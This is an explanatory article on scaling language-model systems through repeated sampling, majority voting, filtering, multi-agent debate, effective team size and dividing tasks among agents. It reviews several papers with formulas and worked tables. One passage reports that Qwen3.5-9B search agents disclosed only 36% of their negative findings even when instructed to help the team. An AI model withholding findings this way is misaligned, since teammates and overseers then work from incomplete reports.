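Bay and Yearick call this difference the identifiability gap. As the number of calls grows, a vote settles on the model's most common answer to each question. Its accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct, and a rare correct answer contributes nothing. They find that the vote has settled within a few dozen calls, while Brown and colleagues put the plateau at around 100. Repeated attempts at the same problem turned out to be nearly independent, so the plateau does not arise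 because the attempts influence one another. (Agents that read each other's answers are a different matter.)

Bay and Yearick's analysis reuses older logs, including Brown's, so we can't use it to locate the plateau for 2026 models. Tran and Kiela tested 2025 models and found that an ensemble with a judge did no better on average than a single agent with the same budget, which suggests that choosing among answers is still difficult.

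Some of the coverage could come from luck, since a model that guesses small whole numbers will eventually hit the right one. Brown and colleagues read 105 pieces of reasoning that had led to correct answers on GSM8K and found that more than 90% were sound. That is encouraging because a better judge could use the reasoning as well as the final answer. They did not check the reasoning on the harder MATH problems, where the coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, so guessing may explain more of that result.

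### When the check makes mistakes

Software tests are less reliable than a proof checker but more reliable than a vote. They run automatically, but they can reject good programs and accept bad ones. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave different results on different runs of the same program. For CodeContests, Brown and colleagues ran the tests on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct. On 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these solutions failed.

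Tests that reject correct programs make coverage look lower than it is, but tests that accept wrong programs do more harm, and making more attempts doesn't help. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the tests accept every correct program but also one wrong program in 100. In 10,000 attempts, about 10 correct programs and 100 wrong ones will pass. If the system returns one of the passing programs at random, it is right about 9% of the time. With 100,000 attempts, both numbers grow tenfold, so the system is still right about 9% of the time. To benefit from very rare successes, a developer needs a check that accepts wrong programs at a lower rate than the model writes correct ones.

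The 56% on SWE-bench Lite depends on already having tests that can recognise a correct repair. A programmer with a new fault to fix may have to write those tests first.

### Many small calls or one large one

When answers can be checked, several attempts with a cheaper model can solve more problems for less money than one attempt with a more expensive model. At 2024 prices, running DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on all of SWE-bench Lite with five attempts per problem cost $10.80 and solved 29.6% of the problems. With the same harness and one attempt per problem, GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%.

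Brown and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llama-3 at equal compute. An 8-billion-parameter model can make roughly nine calls for the compute of one call to a 70-billion-parameter model. For a given amount of compute, the small model always had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F, while the large one almost always did better on CodeContests. But of the three tasks that favoured the small model, only MiniF2F has an automatic check. On the other two, a user would have to choose among the small model's answers, and higher coverage doesn't guarantee a better choice.

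Models from the same family had coverage curves of much the same shape, but shifted sideways, when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts. Raising coverage from one given level to another therefore took about the same multiple of attempts for each model. Switching to a stronger model had about the same effect on coverage as multiplying the weaker model's attempts by a certain factor, at least within one family and on one task.

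### Two findings about majority voting

*More Agents Is All You Need*, a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, made the optimistic case for voting. Its "agents" are independent runs on the same question. According to a summary by the training site DAIR.AI Academy, performance on reasoning, programming and question-answering benchmarks rose steadily with the number of agents. The gains were larger on harder problems and added to those from other techniques, such as better prompts.

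Chen and colleagues got less reassuring results in the same year when they tested GPT-3.5 on four sets of multiple-choice questions: 151 on high-school physics from MMLU, 817 from TruthfulQA, 198 from GPQA (written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry), and 500 from AVeriTeC, which asks whether a claim is true. They collected 400 answers to each question, then simulated a system with K calls by drawing K of those answers at random, with repeats allowed. They averaged the results over 1,000 simulations.

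The two systems studied, Vote and Filter-Vote, each collect K answers from a model. Vote returns the most common answer. Filter-Vote first shows the model each answer with its explanation, asks it to look for mistakes, and discards the answers the model judges wrong. It then returns the most common of the remaining answers, or of all K if none remain. On AVeriTeC, the accuracy of both systems rose and then fell as K went from 2 to 1,000. On the physics questions, Vote's accuracy rose and then fell, while Filter-Vote's fell and then rose.

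Whether more calls help depends on the question. Chen and colleagues call a question easy if the model gives the correct answer most often, and hard if some wrong answer is more common. For one AVeriTeC claim, about renewable energy in Iowa, a single call was correct 67% of the time, so a vote over many calls is almost certain to be right. For another, about late ballots in American elections, a single call was correct 34% of the time and gave one particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a vote over many calls will almost certainly choose that wrong answer.

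This suggests how the two papers could both be right. A question can be easy in this sense even if the model usually gets it wrong, provided its wrong answers are scattered. If 30% of its answers are correct and no wrong answer accounts for more than 5%, a vote over many answers raises accuracy from 30% to nearly 100%. That gain is much bigger than on a question the model already gets right 95% of the time, and it is most likely on open-ended problems with many possible answers. On multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers are split among only a few options, so one of them can easily get more votes than the correct answer.

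### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

The effect is easiest to calculate for questions with two possible answers. Let p be the chance that one call is correct, and suppose the system goes from 2m − 1 votes to 2m + 1. Two more votes can change the result only if one answer leads by a single vote. If the correct answer leads by one, the result changes when both new votes are wrong. If the wrong answer leads by one, it changes when both new votes are correct. Subtracting the chance of the first event from the chance of the second gives the change in accuracy:

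gain = C(2m − 1, m) × (p(1 − p))^m × (2p − 1)

C(2m − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m votes out of 2m − 1. The last factor determines the sign, so every extra pair of votes helps if p is above one half and hurts if p is below it. The middle factor determines how fast the effect fades, which is slower the closer p is to one half.

If the model has a 0.85 probability of answering correctly on 70% of a test's questions and a 0.4 probability on the other 30%, applying the formula to each group gives the following accuracies.

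| Calls | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 71.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 76.3% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 77.7% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 77.8% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 26.7% | 77.6% |
| 21 | 100.0% | 17.4% | 75.2% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.0% | 70.6% |

With more calls, accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly and then levels off. Accuracy on the hard questions falls slowly, because the 0.4 chance of a correct answer on each call is close to one half, and it keeps falling long after the easy questions have stopped improving. Going from five calls to seven adds 1.0 point to the overall score through the easy questions and removes 0.8 through the hard ones. Going from seven to nine adds 0.5 and removes 0.7. The overall score therefore peaks at seven calls, although three calls already give about three quarters of the improvement.

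As the number of calls grows, accuracy approaches 70%, the share of questions that are easy, which is lower than the 71.5% the model scores with one call. Voting eventually gains 10.5 points by correcting the 15% of easy questions that a single call gets wrong, but it loses 12 points on the 40% of hard questions that a single call gets right.

Chen and colleagues give a formula for the best number of calls. Write α for the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ for the chance of a correct answer on an easy and a hard one. The best number is

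K* = 2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For this test, the formula gives 2 × log(8.17) / log(1.88), or 6.64. The number of calls has to be odd to avoid ties, and the nearest odd number is seven, which matches the table.

### A mistake in the published theorem

The same paper has a theorem about when each shape of curve appears, but its conditions are wrong in both the preprint and the version that Chen and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They contradict the calculation above. The theorem compares α with the share of easy questions needed for the first extra pair of votes to help, which is 35% in the example. According to the theorem, accuracy rises and then falls when α is below this threshold, and keeps rising when α is above it. In the example α is 70%, so accuracy should keep rising, but it peaks at seven calls.

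The error is in the preprint's proof, which takes p₁(1 − p₁) to be larger than p₂(1 − p₂) when p₁ + p₂ is above 1. It is smaller, because p₁ is then further from one half than p₂ is. Correcting this gives the following four cases.

| | Share of easy questions above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ + p₂ above 1 | Rises, then falls | Falls throughout |
| p₁ + p₂ below 1 | Rises throughout | Falls, then rises |

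The paper's simulations fit the corrected theorem. With p₁ at 0.85 and p₂ at 0.1, accuracy rose throughout when 60% of the questions were easy, but fell and then rose when 40% were. With p₁ at 0.65, p₂ at 0.4 and 60% easy questions, the printed theorem predicts a steady rise, but accuracy peaked at 30 calls. The formula for K* is correct, although the condition the paper attaches to it is reversed. The mistake therefore affects the stated conditions for a peak in accuracy, but not the main finding.

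### What filtering changes

A filter can turn a hard question into an easy one, because the vote then counts only the answers that the filter keeps. In the ballot question, 34% of answers are correct and 56% give the leading wrong answer. If the filter keeps 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, those shares become 27% and 22% of the original answers, and a large vote picks the correct answer. The filter has to keep correct answers at least 1.65 times as often as wrong ones for this to happen, and if it discards both equally often, it changes only the cost.

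GPT-3.5 was only modestly good at judging its own answers. Chen and colleagues classed 53% of the physics questions as easy for Vote and 56% as easy for Filter-Vote. On TruthfulQA, the best result with the filter was worse than the best result without it, perhaps because a model that consistently gives a false answer will also approve it on review. Filter-Vote also uses about twice as many calls as Vote for the same K, because the model has to review every answer, so comparing them at equal K favors Filter-Vote.

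### Choosing the number of calls

Since more calls can make a system worse, a developer needs some way to predict the best number. Chen and colleagues propose fitting a curve to each question, with accuracy approaching 100% on easy questions and zero on hard ones:

accuracy on a hard question = exp(−c₁K − c₂√K + c₃)

For an easy question, the formula is one minus an expression of the same form, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants for each question. On simulated questions, the researchers fitted the curves to results with one to five calls and predicted the results for up to 100. The typical error was between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The extrapolation is impressive, but the simulated tests had only two levels of difficulty, unlike real tests. The predictions were also accurate on the real question sets, more so for Vote than for Filter-Vote, but the researchers had fitted those curves to results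 with up to 100 calls.

The method needs a sample of questions with known answers, because the model's answers alone don't show whether the most common one is right. With that sample, a user can choose the number of calls for a set of similar questions, but can't determine whether voting will make a correct answer less likely on a particular new question.

GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 are several generations old, and the numbers measured on them will not carry over to newer models. A better model changes the best number of calls as well as the starting accuracy. In the example, going from one call to 101 lowers accuracy from 71.5% to 70.6%. Suppose an improved model raises the chance of a correct answer on the hard questions from 40% to 55%, and nothing else changes. Going from one call to 101 then raises accuracy from 76% to about 95%, because the correct answer is now the most likely one on every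 question.

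## How much independent evidence does a team of agents hold?

Voting helps less when the voters make the same mistakes. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, and agents that read one another's answers may start to copy those answers. Effective team size measures this loss as the number of independent agents that would supply as much evidence as the actual team, and it is below two for many teams of thirty.

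### Counting correlated agents

Suppose a team has N agents, and the correlation between any two agents' results is ρ (rho). A ρ of 0 means that one agent's success reveals nothing about another's, and a ρ of 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. Then

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Averaging the results of N independent agents divides the variance by N. If each pair of results has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large, so the average is only as reliable as that of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview people who resemble one another, such as pupils from one school.

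Thirty agents with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 count as 30/15.5, or about 1.9, independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

| Correlation | 5 agents | 30 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Correlated errors can make a majority vote much less accurate. If each agent is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of thirty independent agents is right about 87% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the vote is right only about 61% of the time, barely better than one agent.

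### The Ringelmann scaling law

To predict the effective size of a larger team, one has to know how the correlation changes as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, model it as a power law, ρ = cN^(−β), which gives

effective team size = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

They named the law after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling experiments, published in 1913, showed that people pull less hard per head in larger groups. The constant c sets the level of correlation, and β determines which of three regimes a team falls into:

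- If β is 0, the correlation stays the same at every size and the effective size levels off at 1/c. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this a hard ceiling.
- If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but only in proportion to N^β. With β at 0.25, doubling it takes 16 times as many agents.
- If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to N.

They fitted the law to 44 combinations of model, task and type of communication. None was in the linear regime.

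The paper's main measure of effective size is the diversity of the team's answers, calculated as 2^H, where H is the entropy of the answers in bits. Ten agents that all agree count as one, ten that split evenly between two answers count as two, and ten with different answers count as ten. A second measure uses the correlation between agents in whether they answer correctly.

### Debate, self-correction and noise

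The central experiment used up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The agents answered 724 difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU ("MMLU-Hard"), 198 from GPQA Diamond, and 1,017 word problems with numerical answers from GSM-Hard. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice. The team's answer was the most common one.

The three conditions differed only in the text that an agent read before revising. In the debate, it read the other agents' answers and short explanations. In self-correction, it read its own previous answer, presented as if a teammate had written it. In the noise condition, it read answers that agents had given to other questions, so the text looked like a debate but was irrelevant. Teams of 30 had these effective sizes, measured by answer diversity:

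| Condition | MMLU-Hard | GSM-Hard | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1.12 | 1.79 | 1.15 |
| Self-correction | 1.21 | 6.10 | 1.29 |
| Noise | 1.37 | 6.44 | 1.76 |

On GSM-Hard, the debating team's figure reached a ceiling near 1.8, while the figure for teams without peer influence reached about 6 and was still rising slowly, with β around 0.25. Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B showed the same contrast. On the multiple-choice tasks, the figure had a hard ceiling in every condition.

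Debate corrected some agents. In GSM-Hard teams of ten, 8.8% of agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one and only 0.5% switched from right to wrong. But agents also converged on the same wrong answers. With 30 agents, the debating team was unanimous and wrong on 26% of the GSM-Hard questions, compared with 3% for self-correction.

Bertalanič and Fortuna derive this convergence from a simple model. In each round, an agent with a minority answer reads k other agents, and each one that holds the most common answer wins it over with probability a. After t rounds the correlation is approximately

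ρ = 1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − a)^(kt)

where ρ₀ is the correlation before the debate. If ρ₀ is 0.5 and a is 0.05, reading four agents in each of three rounds raises the correlation to 0.73. Reading two agents in each of six rounds should have the same effect, because only the product kt matters. In the experiment, those two schedules produced correlations within 0.04 of each other, though the match was looser for short debates. Letting agents read fewer teammates therefore preserves little independence if they then debate for longer.

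### Why the gain may come from re-evaluation

A single agent answered 10.0% of the GSM-Hard problems correctly. Thirty agents scored 26.4% after debate and 28.2% after self-correction, in which each agent reread only its own work. The improvement over a single agent is therefore not strong evidence for debate. A statistical test showed that debate and self-correction differed by less than five percentage points on all three tasks.

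The noise condition, in which agents saw irrelevant text, helps to explain this result. On GSM-Hard, irrelevant text led to nearly the same effective size as an agent's own earlier answer at every number of agents, and the same held for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The two should have had different effects if agents needed information from their teammates to reconsider usefully. Accuracy from voting on the unrevised answers also stayed flat from 2 agents to 30. This suggests that the benefit came mostly from giving each agent another chance to answer, which a single agent can also have.

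That benefit may be as large as it is partly because the prompt told agents to state their answer before explaining it. In the first round, agents had to answer before working through the problem, but when they revised, they could read reasoning that had already been written. A single agent allowed to reason before answering might have started well above 10%.

The noise was also an imperfect placebo. On the multiple-choice tasks, it left agents less correlated than self-correction did, so the irrelevant text seems to have disturbed their answers. The case against debate is therefore strongest on GSM-Hard, and it concerns teams built from copies of one model. Debate also uses far more prompt tokens, because every agent has to read every other agent's output. On GSM-Hard, the debating team used 64,000 prompt tokens per effective agent, compared with 1,400 for the self-correcting team.

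### Diverse answers and independent evidence

The effective size of 6 on GSM-Hard overstates how many useful opinions the team had. A word problem has many possible wrong answers, and agents that make different errors raise the diversity without bringing the team closer to the solution. When each answer was scored only as right or wrong, the correlation among 30 agents was 0.91 for debate and 0.69 for self-correction. Those correlations give effective sizes of about 1.1 and 1.4, which fit the small difference in accuracy much better than 1.8 and 6 do.

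The paper is also inconsistent about agents that never communicate. Its discussion of earlier work says that independent samples have zero correlation by construction, so 30 of them should count as 30. Yet the fitted values of c for first-round answers, which agents gave without communicating, are 0.93 on MMLU-Hard, 0.43 on GSM-Hard and 0.86 on GPQA.

Both claims can be true if they refer to different correlations. Repeated attempts at one question can be independent, as Bay and Yearick found. Across a whole test, however, the agents' results are correlated because some questions are hard for every copy of the model. Answer diversity can also be low even when attempts are independent, because a confident model usually gives the same answer. If a model answers a two-option question correctly 90% of the time, a majority vote over thirty independent attempts is almost certain to be right, but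 their answer diversity is only about 1.4.

Removing the effect of shared difficulty changes the count substantially. On MMLU-Hard, the remaining correlation was 0.74 for debate, 0.33 for self-correction and 0.04 for noise. The formula then gives teams of 30 effective sizes of about 1.3, 2.8 and 14, respectively. These estimates are rough, since the same method gave impossible correlations above 1 on GSM-Hard. They support the finding that debate makes agents depend on one another, but they show that a low effective size can also come from the shared difficulty of the test questions.

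### How well the law predicts

The law fitted the results closely, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of at least 0.97 in every case. A high R² does not show that the estimated ceiling is accurate, however, because Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted effective size divided by N. If the effective size hardly changes, that ratio falls roughly as 1/N whatever the exact ceiling is. For Llama debating GPQA questions, the fit had an R² of 0.992 and implied a ceiling of 1.8, but the 30 agents had an effective size of only 1.2.

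In a harder test, the Ringelmann law was fitted only to teams of two, three and five Qwen agents and then used to predict the effective size of teams of 7 to 30. Its average error was 5.5%. The error was 32% for a more general power law and 73% for a logistic curve, but each of these had three constants to estimate from three team sizes. Fixing β at 0 in the Ringelmann law, which assumes a constant correlation, raised its error only to 8.3%, so that assumption accounts for most of the law's accuracy. The result is still useful, because a developer could learn from a small trial that a team is close to its ceiling.

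Nearly all the evidence comes from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The exception among the teams was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose debates had effective sizes of only 1.04 on GSM-Hard and 1.10 on GPQA. Answers from Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model also agreed with each other more than answers from the 7-billion-parameter one. Some of that agreement is harmless, because better models agree on right answers. The experiments did not include teams of the strongest models, agents with tools or agents with different roles, all of which could add evidence that copies of a small model lack.

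### Effective channels

A February 2026 study approached the same problem through information theory. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, define an effective channel as one independent source of information about the answer. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way form one channel, and two that take different routes form two. Let X be the question, Y the correct answer and Z everything the agents write. Then

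I(Z; Y | X) ≤ H(Y | X)

The left side is the information that the agents' writing adds about the answer, and the right side is the uncertainty that remains after reading the question. No team can remove more uncertainty than the question leaves. This bound also applies to a single agent, so by itself it cannot explain why adding identical agents stops helping so soon.

Yang and colleagues assume that the missing evidence consists of independent pieces and that each channel reveals any given piece with probability α. On average, K channels recover at least a share 1 − (1 − α)^K of the evidence. With α at 0.3, this minimum is 51% for two channels, 83% for five and 97% for ten. Returns diminish even when every channel is independent, and an agent that repeats another's reasoning does not increase K.

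K cannot be observed directly, so the researchers estimate it by turning each agent's output into a vector that represents its meaning. The estimate, K*, is 1 when all the vectors point the same way and equals the number of outputs when they are all at right angles to one another.

### Identical and mixed teams

Yang and colleagues tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks, using Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some teams had identical agents. In others, the agents had different models, different personas (instructions such as "You are a careful logician"), or both. The table shows the average results for voting.

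| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.5% |
| Different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Debate produced similar figures, with a best accuracy of 77.4% for teams that mixed both. The main result is that two diverse agents can do as well as 16 identical ones.

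That comparison favors mixed teams because the score for identical agents is an average over three teams, one for each model. If those teams scored 50%, 65% and 80%, a mixed team that scored 71.5% would beat their average of 65% but do much worse than copies of the best model, which is the model a developer would use.

A vote between two agents also can't beat their average accuracy unless the method of breaking ties does better than chance. When the agents agree, the vote changes nothing, and when they disagree, a random choice between them is right as often as the two are on average. The pair's advantage over 16 identical agents must therefore come from its particular models and prompts or from the method of breaking ties, not from pooling independent evidence.

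Some of the gain from personas may also come from fixing a bad prompt. In an additional test on formal logic, identical gpt-5-mini agents scored between 0% and 6%, while agents with varied prompts scored between 35% and 55%. The identical agents did far worse than guessing, probably because of a fault in the prompt or in how the software read their answers.

Agents can also differ in wording without holding different evidence, because a persona can change how an agent explains itself without changing what it knows. On ARC, a set of school science questions, personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 but improved the accuracy of a vote by only 0.2 points. Mixing models raised K* less, to 1.25, but improved accuracy by 2.5 points.

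### Better reasoning can narrow a search

Agents can also become redundant without copying one another, if they all make the same sensible choice. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 40 agents searched for a hidden combination of components, such as the software settings that trigger a fault or the forces that govern a moving object. In each round, they tested possible components and could share the results with a set number of teammates. A negative result helped the whole team because it ruled out every combination containing that component.

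The researchers calculated how many teammates each agent must hear from before wrong combinations die out faster than new ones appear. They predicted about 11 teammates for the software task and 6 for the physics task, and simple rule-based agents came close to these numbers. Language-model agents often needed more, partly because they left out negative findings. When Qwen3.5-9B agents could choose what to report, they disclosed only 36% of their negative findings, even with instructions to help the team.

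Stronger reasoning usually raised the requirement or left it unchanged. When Zheng and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna from none to the highest level, the average number of distinct components that agents tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 in the software task and from 14.2 to 8.8 in the physics task. The agents concentrated on the options that looked most informative, so they had less new information to share with each other.

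Each agent was still at least as likely to complete the search as before. An agent can test fewer options and still succeed if it tests the right ones. The study covered only six hidden combinations per task, but it suggests that a better model can raise a team's success while reducing what each additional copy contributes.

### What mixing models buys and costs

Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested debating teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents. With 30 agents, mixing raised the effective size from 1.12 to 1.34 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.79 to 2.25 on GSM-Hard and from 1.15 to 1.27 on GPQA. Mixing raised the hard ceiling but did not remove it, because β stayed at 0 on all three tasks, although they describe the result in their abstract as an escape from the ceiling.

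The improvement was small because different models still agreed most of the time. On MMLU-Hard, agreement was 0.88 between agents running the same model and 0.83 between agents running different models. By the formula, even a team of unlimited size whose models all agreed at this lower rate would have an effective size of only 1/0.83, or about 1.2.

The combined team was less accurate than the all-Qwen team on MMLU-Hard (44.5% against 57.9%), more accurate on GSM-Hard (32.0% against 26.4%) and about as accurate on GPQA. The mixed teams answered different sets of questions, so these comparisons are only suggestive. The gain on GSM-Hard may also have little to do with diversity, since Llama alone scored about 17% there and Qwen alone about 10%.

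A much weaker member can make a team's vote less accurate. For example, suppose three agents vote on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent.

| Accuracy of the three agents | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 90% |
| 80%, 80%, 60% | 83% |
| 80%, 80%, 40% | 77% |
| 80%, 40%, 40% | 54% |

One strong agent scores 80%. When a third agent joins two strong ones, it affects the result only on questions where those two disagree, so it helps if it is right more than half the time on those questions. An agent with a low average score could still help if it knows what the others don't. When weak agents are in the majority, they can outvote the strong one, and the team does far worse than its best member.

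If the strong agents are copies that almost always make the same errors, they seldom disagree, so a single weak agent does little good or harm. Mixing models is most promising when they have similar ability but fail on different questions, and the fair comparison is with the best of those models given the same compute. If the system can reliably check answers, a weak agent can't outvote a correct answer, and the only downside of including it is the compute it uses.

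## When does dividing a task among agents help?

Agents that all answer the same question can only pool their answers. Agents can instead split a task so that each does a different part, and the result then depends on how independent the parts are. Kim and colleagues tested teams of agents on six benchmarks. The teams did very well on financial analysis and very badly on planning, and the average effect across all six benchmarks was close to zero.

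### Amdahl's law and the cost of coordination

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that can't be divided limits how much extra processors can speed it up. The same arithmetic applies to agents. If a share p of the work divides evenly among n agents and one agent has to do the rest alone, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

When 90% of the work is divisible, ten agents need 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the time one agent needs, so they finish 5.3 times faster. A hundred agents finish 9.2 times faster. No team can be more than ten times faster, because the indivisible tenth takes the same time however many agents there are.

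Amdahl's law leaves out coordination overhead, which is the tokens and time agents spend working together and the information lost in the process. If every agent after the first adds a fixed amount of time, because someone has to brief it and read its report, the best team size for a given job depends heavily on that amount.

| Time each extra agent adds | Best team size | Speed-up at that size | Speed-up with 100 agents |
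|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the original job | 30 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 9 or 10 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 3 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

In the second row, a hundred agents are slower than one.

### Errors over many steps

If each step in a twenty-step task is 95% reliable, the whole chain succeeds only 36% of the time. Giving each step to a different agent doesn't change that figure, and agents can lose information at every handoff. To do better, the team has to catch mistakes before the next step builds on them.

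*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that divides a task into single steps and gives each step to fresh calls of a small model. It was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For each move, MAKER collected the model's answers as votes until one move was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong. MAKER solved the 20-disc puzzle without an error.

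A short calculation shows why voting on each step works so well. Suppose there are two possible answers, each call is independently right with probability p, and voting stops when one answer leads by k votes. The chance of accepting the wrong answer is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

With p at 0.95 and a lead of three, the chance of getting a step wrong is 1 in 6,860, so twenty steps succeed 99.7% of the time instead of 36% without voting. A million-step task would still almost certainly fail with a lead of three, but would have a 98% chance of success with a lead of six. The average number of calls per step rises only from 3.3 to 6.7, although the task is 50,000 times longer.

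The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The prompt contained a rule that determines the next move from the current position and the previous move, so the agents didn't have to plan. The position contains everything a new agent needs, so a handoff loses no information, and software can easily check whether two proposed moves are the same. In most projects, nobody can write out the steps in advance, and if every agent misreads a client's request in the same way, the misreading wins the vote. MAKER also had to make its moves in order, so using many agents made it more reliable, but Amdahl's limit on speed still applied.

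### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, tested less tidy tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, most of them with three working agents:

- Separate agents worked alone, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Debating agents exchanged messages over three rounds and tried to reach a consensus.
- Orchestrated agents worked under an orchestrator for as many as five rounds.
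- Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also let the workers write to one another.

The researchers ran these arrangements on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They count 260 configurations, each a combination of model, arrangement and benchmark. The table shows the average success of a single agent and the change relative to it for the best and worst teams.

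| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (orchestrated) | +57% (separate) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | +9.2% (debating) | −35% (separate) |
| Workbench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | +5.6% (debating) | −11% (separate) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (separate) | −19.2% (orchestrated) |
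| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (separate) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (separate) |

The mean change across the 24 combinations of team and benchmark was −0.3%, but it would be about −15% without the financial analysis benchmark. The separate agents came last on five of the six benchmarks, but they never voted, so this isn't evidence against majority voting.

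The agents' logs help explain the two extremes. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory, so assigning the first two jobs to separate agents only created messages. On a question about a company merger, however, three agents can work at the same time, with one studying regulatory news, another reading the company's filings and a third assessing the effect on operations. The single agent searched these sources one after another and didn't get far into any of them.

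### Whether the budgets were equal

Kim and colleagues say they matched the total budget for reasoning, at an average of 4,800 tokens per trial. Other figures in their paper are hard to reconcile with that. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three debating agents could take 27 in total and three orchestrated workers could take 45. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns per task, and hybrid teams averaged 44.3. Single agents achieved 67.7 successes per thousand tokens in the paper's units, compared with 13.6 for hybrid teams. Since the two succeeded about equally often, the hybrid teams must have used nearly five times as many tokens.

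This makes the losses on PlanCraft stronger evidence against teams, because they did worse despite doing more work. It also weakens the result on financial analysis. Those questions take a human expert 15 to 30 minutes, and a single agent limited to 10 steps may have run out of steps. Some of the 81% could therefore come from extra searching, which a single agent with a larger budget could also have done. Tran and Kiela's equal-budget tests on reasoning removed most of the advantage of teams, but their agents had no sources to search, so the tests don't show whether the same would happen in financial research.

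### When one agent already does well

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the success of each configuration from features of the model, the task and the team. The coefficient for the number of agents, which enters as a logarithm, came to

0.040 − 0.236 × (success of one agent)

where the success of one agent is in standard deviations above or below its mean. Adding agents helps when this expression is positive. It reaches zero at 0.17 standard deviations, which the researchers convert to a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, they expect coordination to cost more than it brings in, since there are fewer failures left to correct.

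The evidence for this threshold is weaker than it appears. The estimated effect of team size when a single agent's success is average, 0.040, could easily be zero (p = 0.487). The teams in the regression had at most four members, including the orchestrator, and their size was tied to how they were organised, so the regression was poorly suited to detecting an effect of size alone.

If the 260 results are treated as independent, the −0.236 coefficient has a p-value of 0.004, which means that so strong a pattern would rarely arise by chance. But the results come from only six benchmarks. When the researchers allowed for similarity between results on the same benchmark, the p-value rose to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They still call the threshold effect their most robust finding, but the coefficient that passed the stricter test was the one for single-agent success itself. That coefficient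 shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team.

Scores for individual models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench give a more direct check of the 45% rule. Kim and colleagues report that the rule held for 94% of the 16 model-benchmark pairs. Their scores reproduce that figure if each model is credited with the best of its four teams, which favors teams. With the average of the four teams instead, the rule is more reliable above 45% than below it. Teams did worse than the single agent in all seven pairs where that agent scored 45% or more, and better in six of the nine where it scored less.

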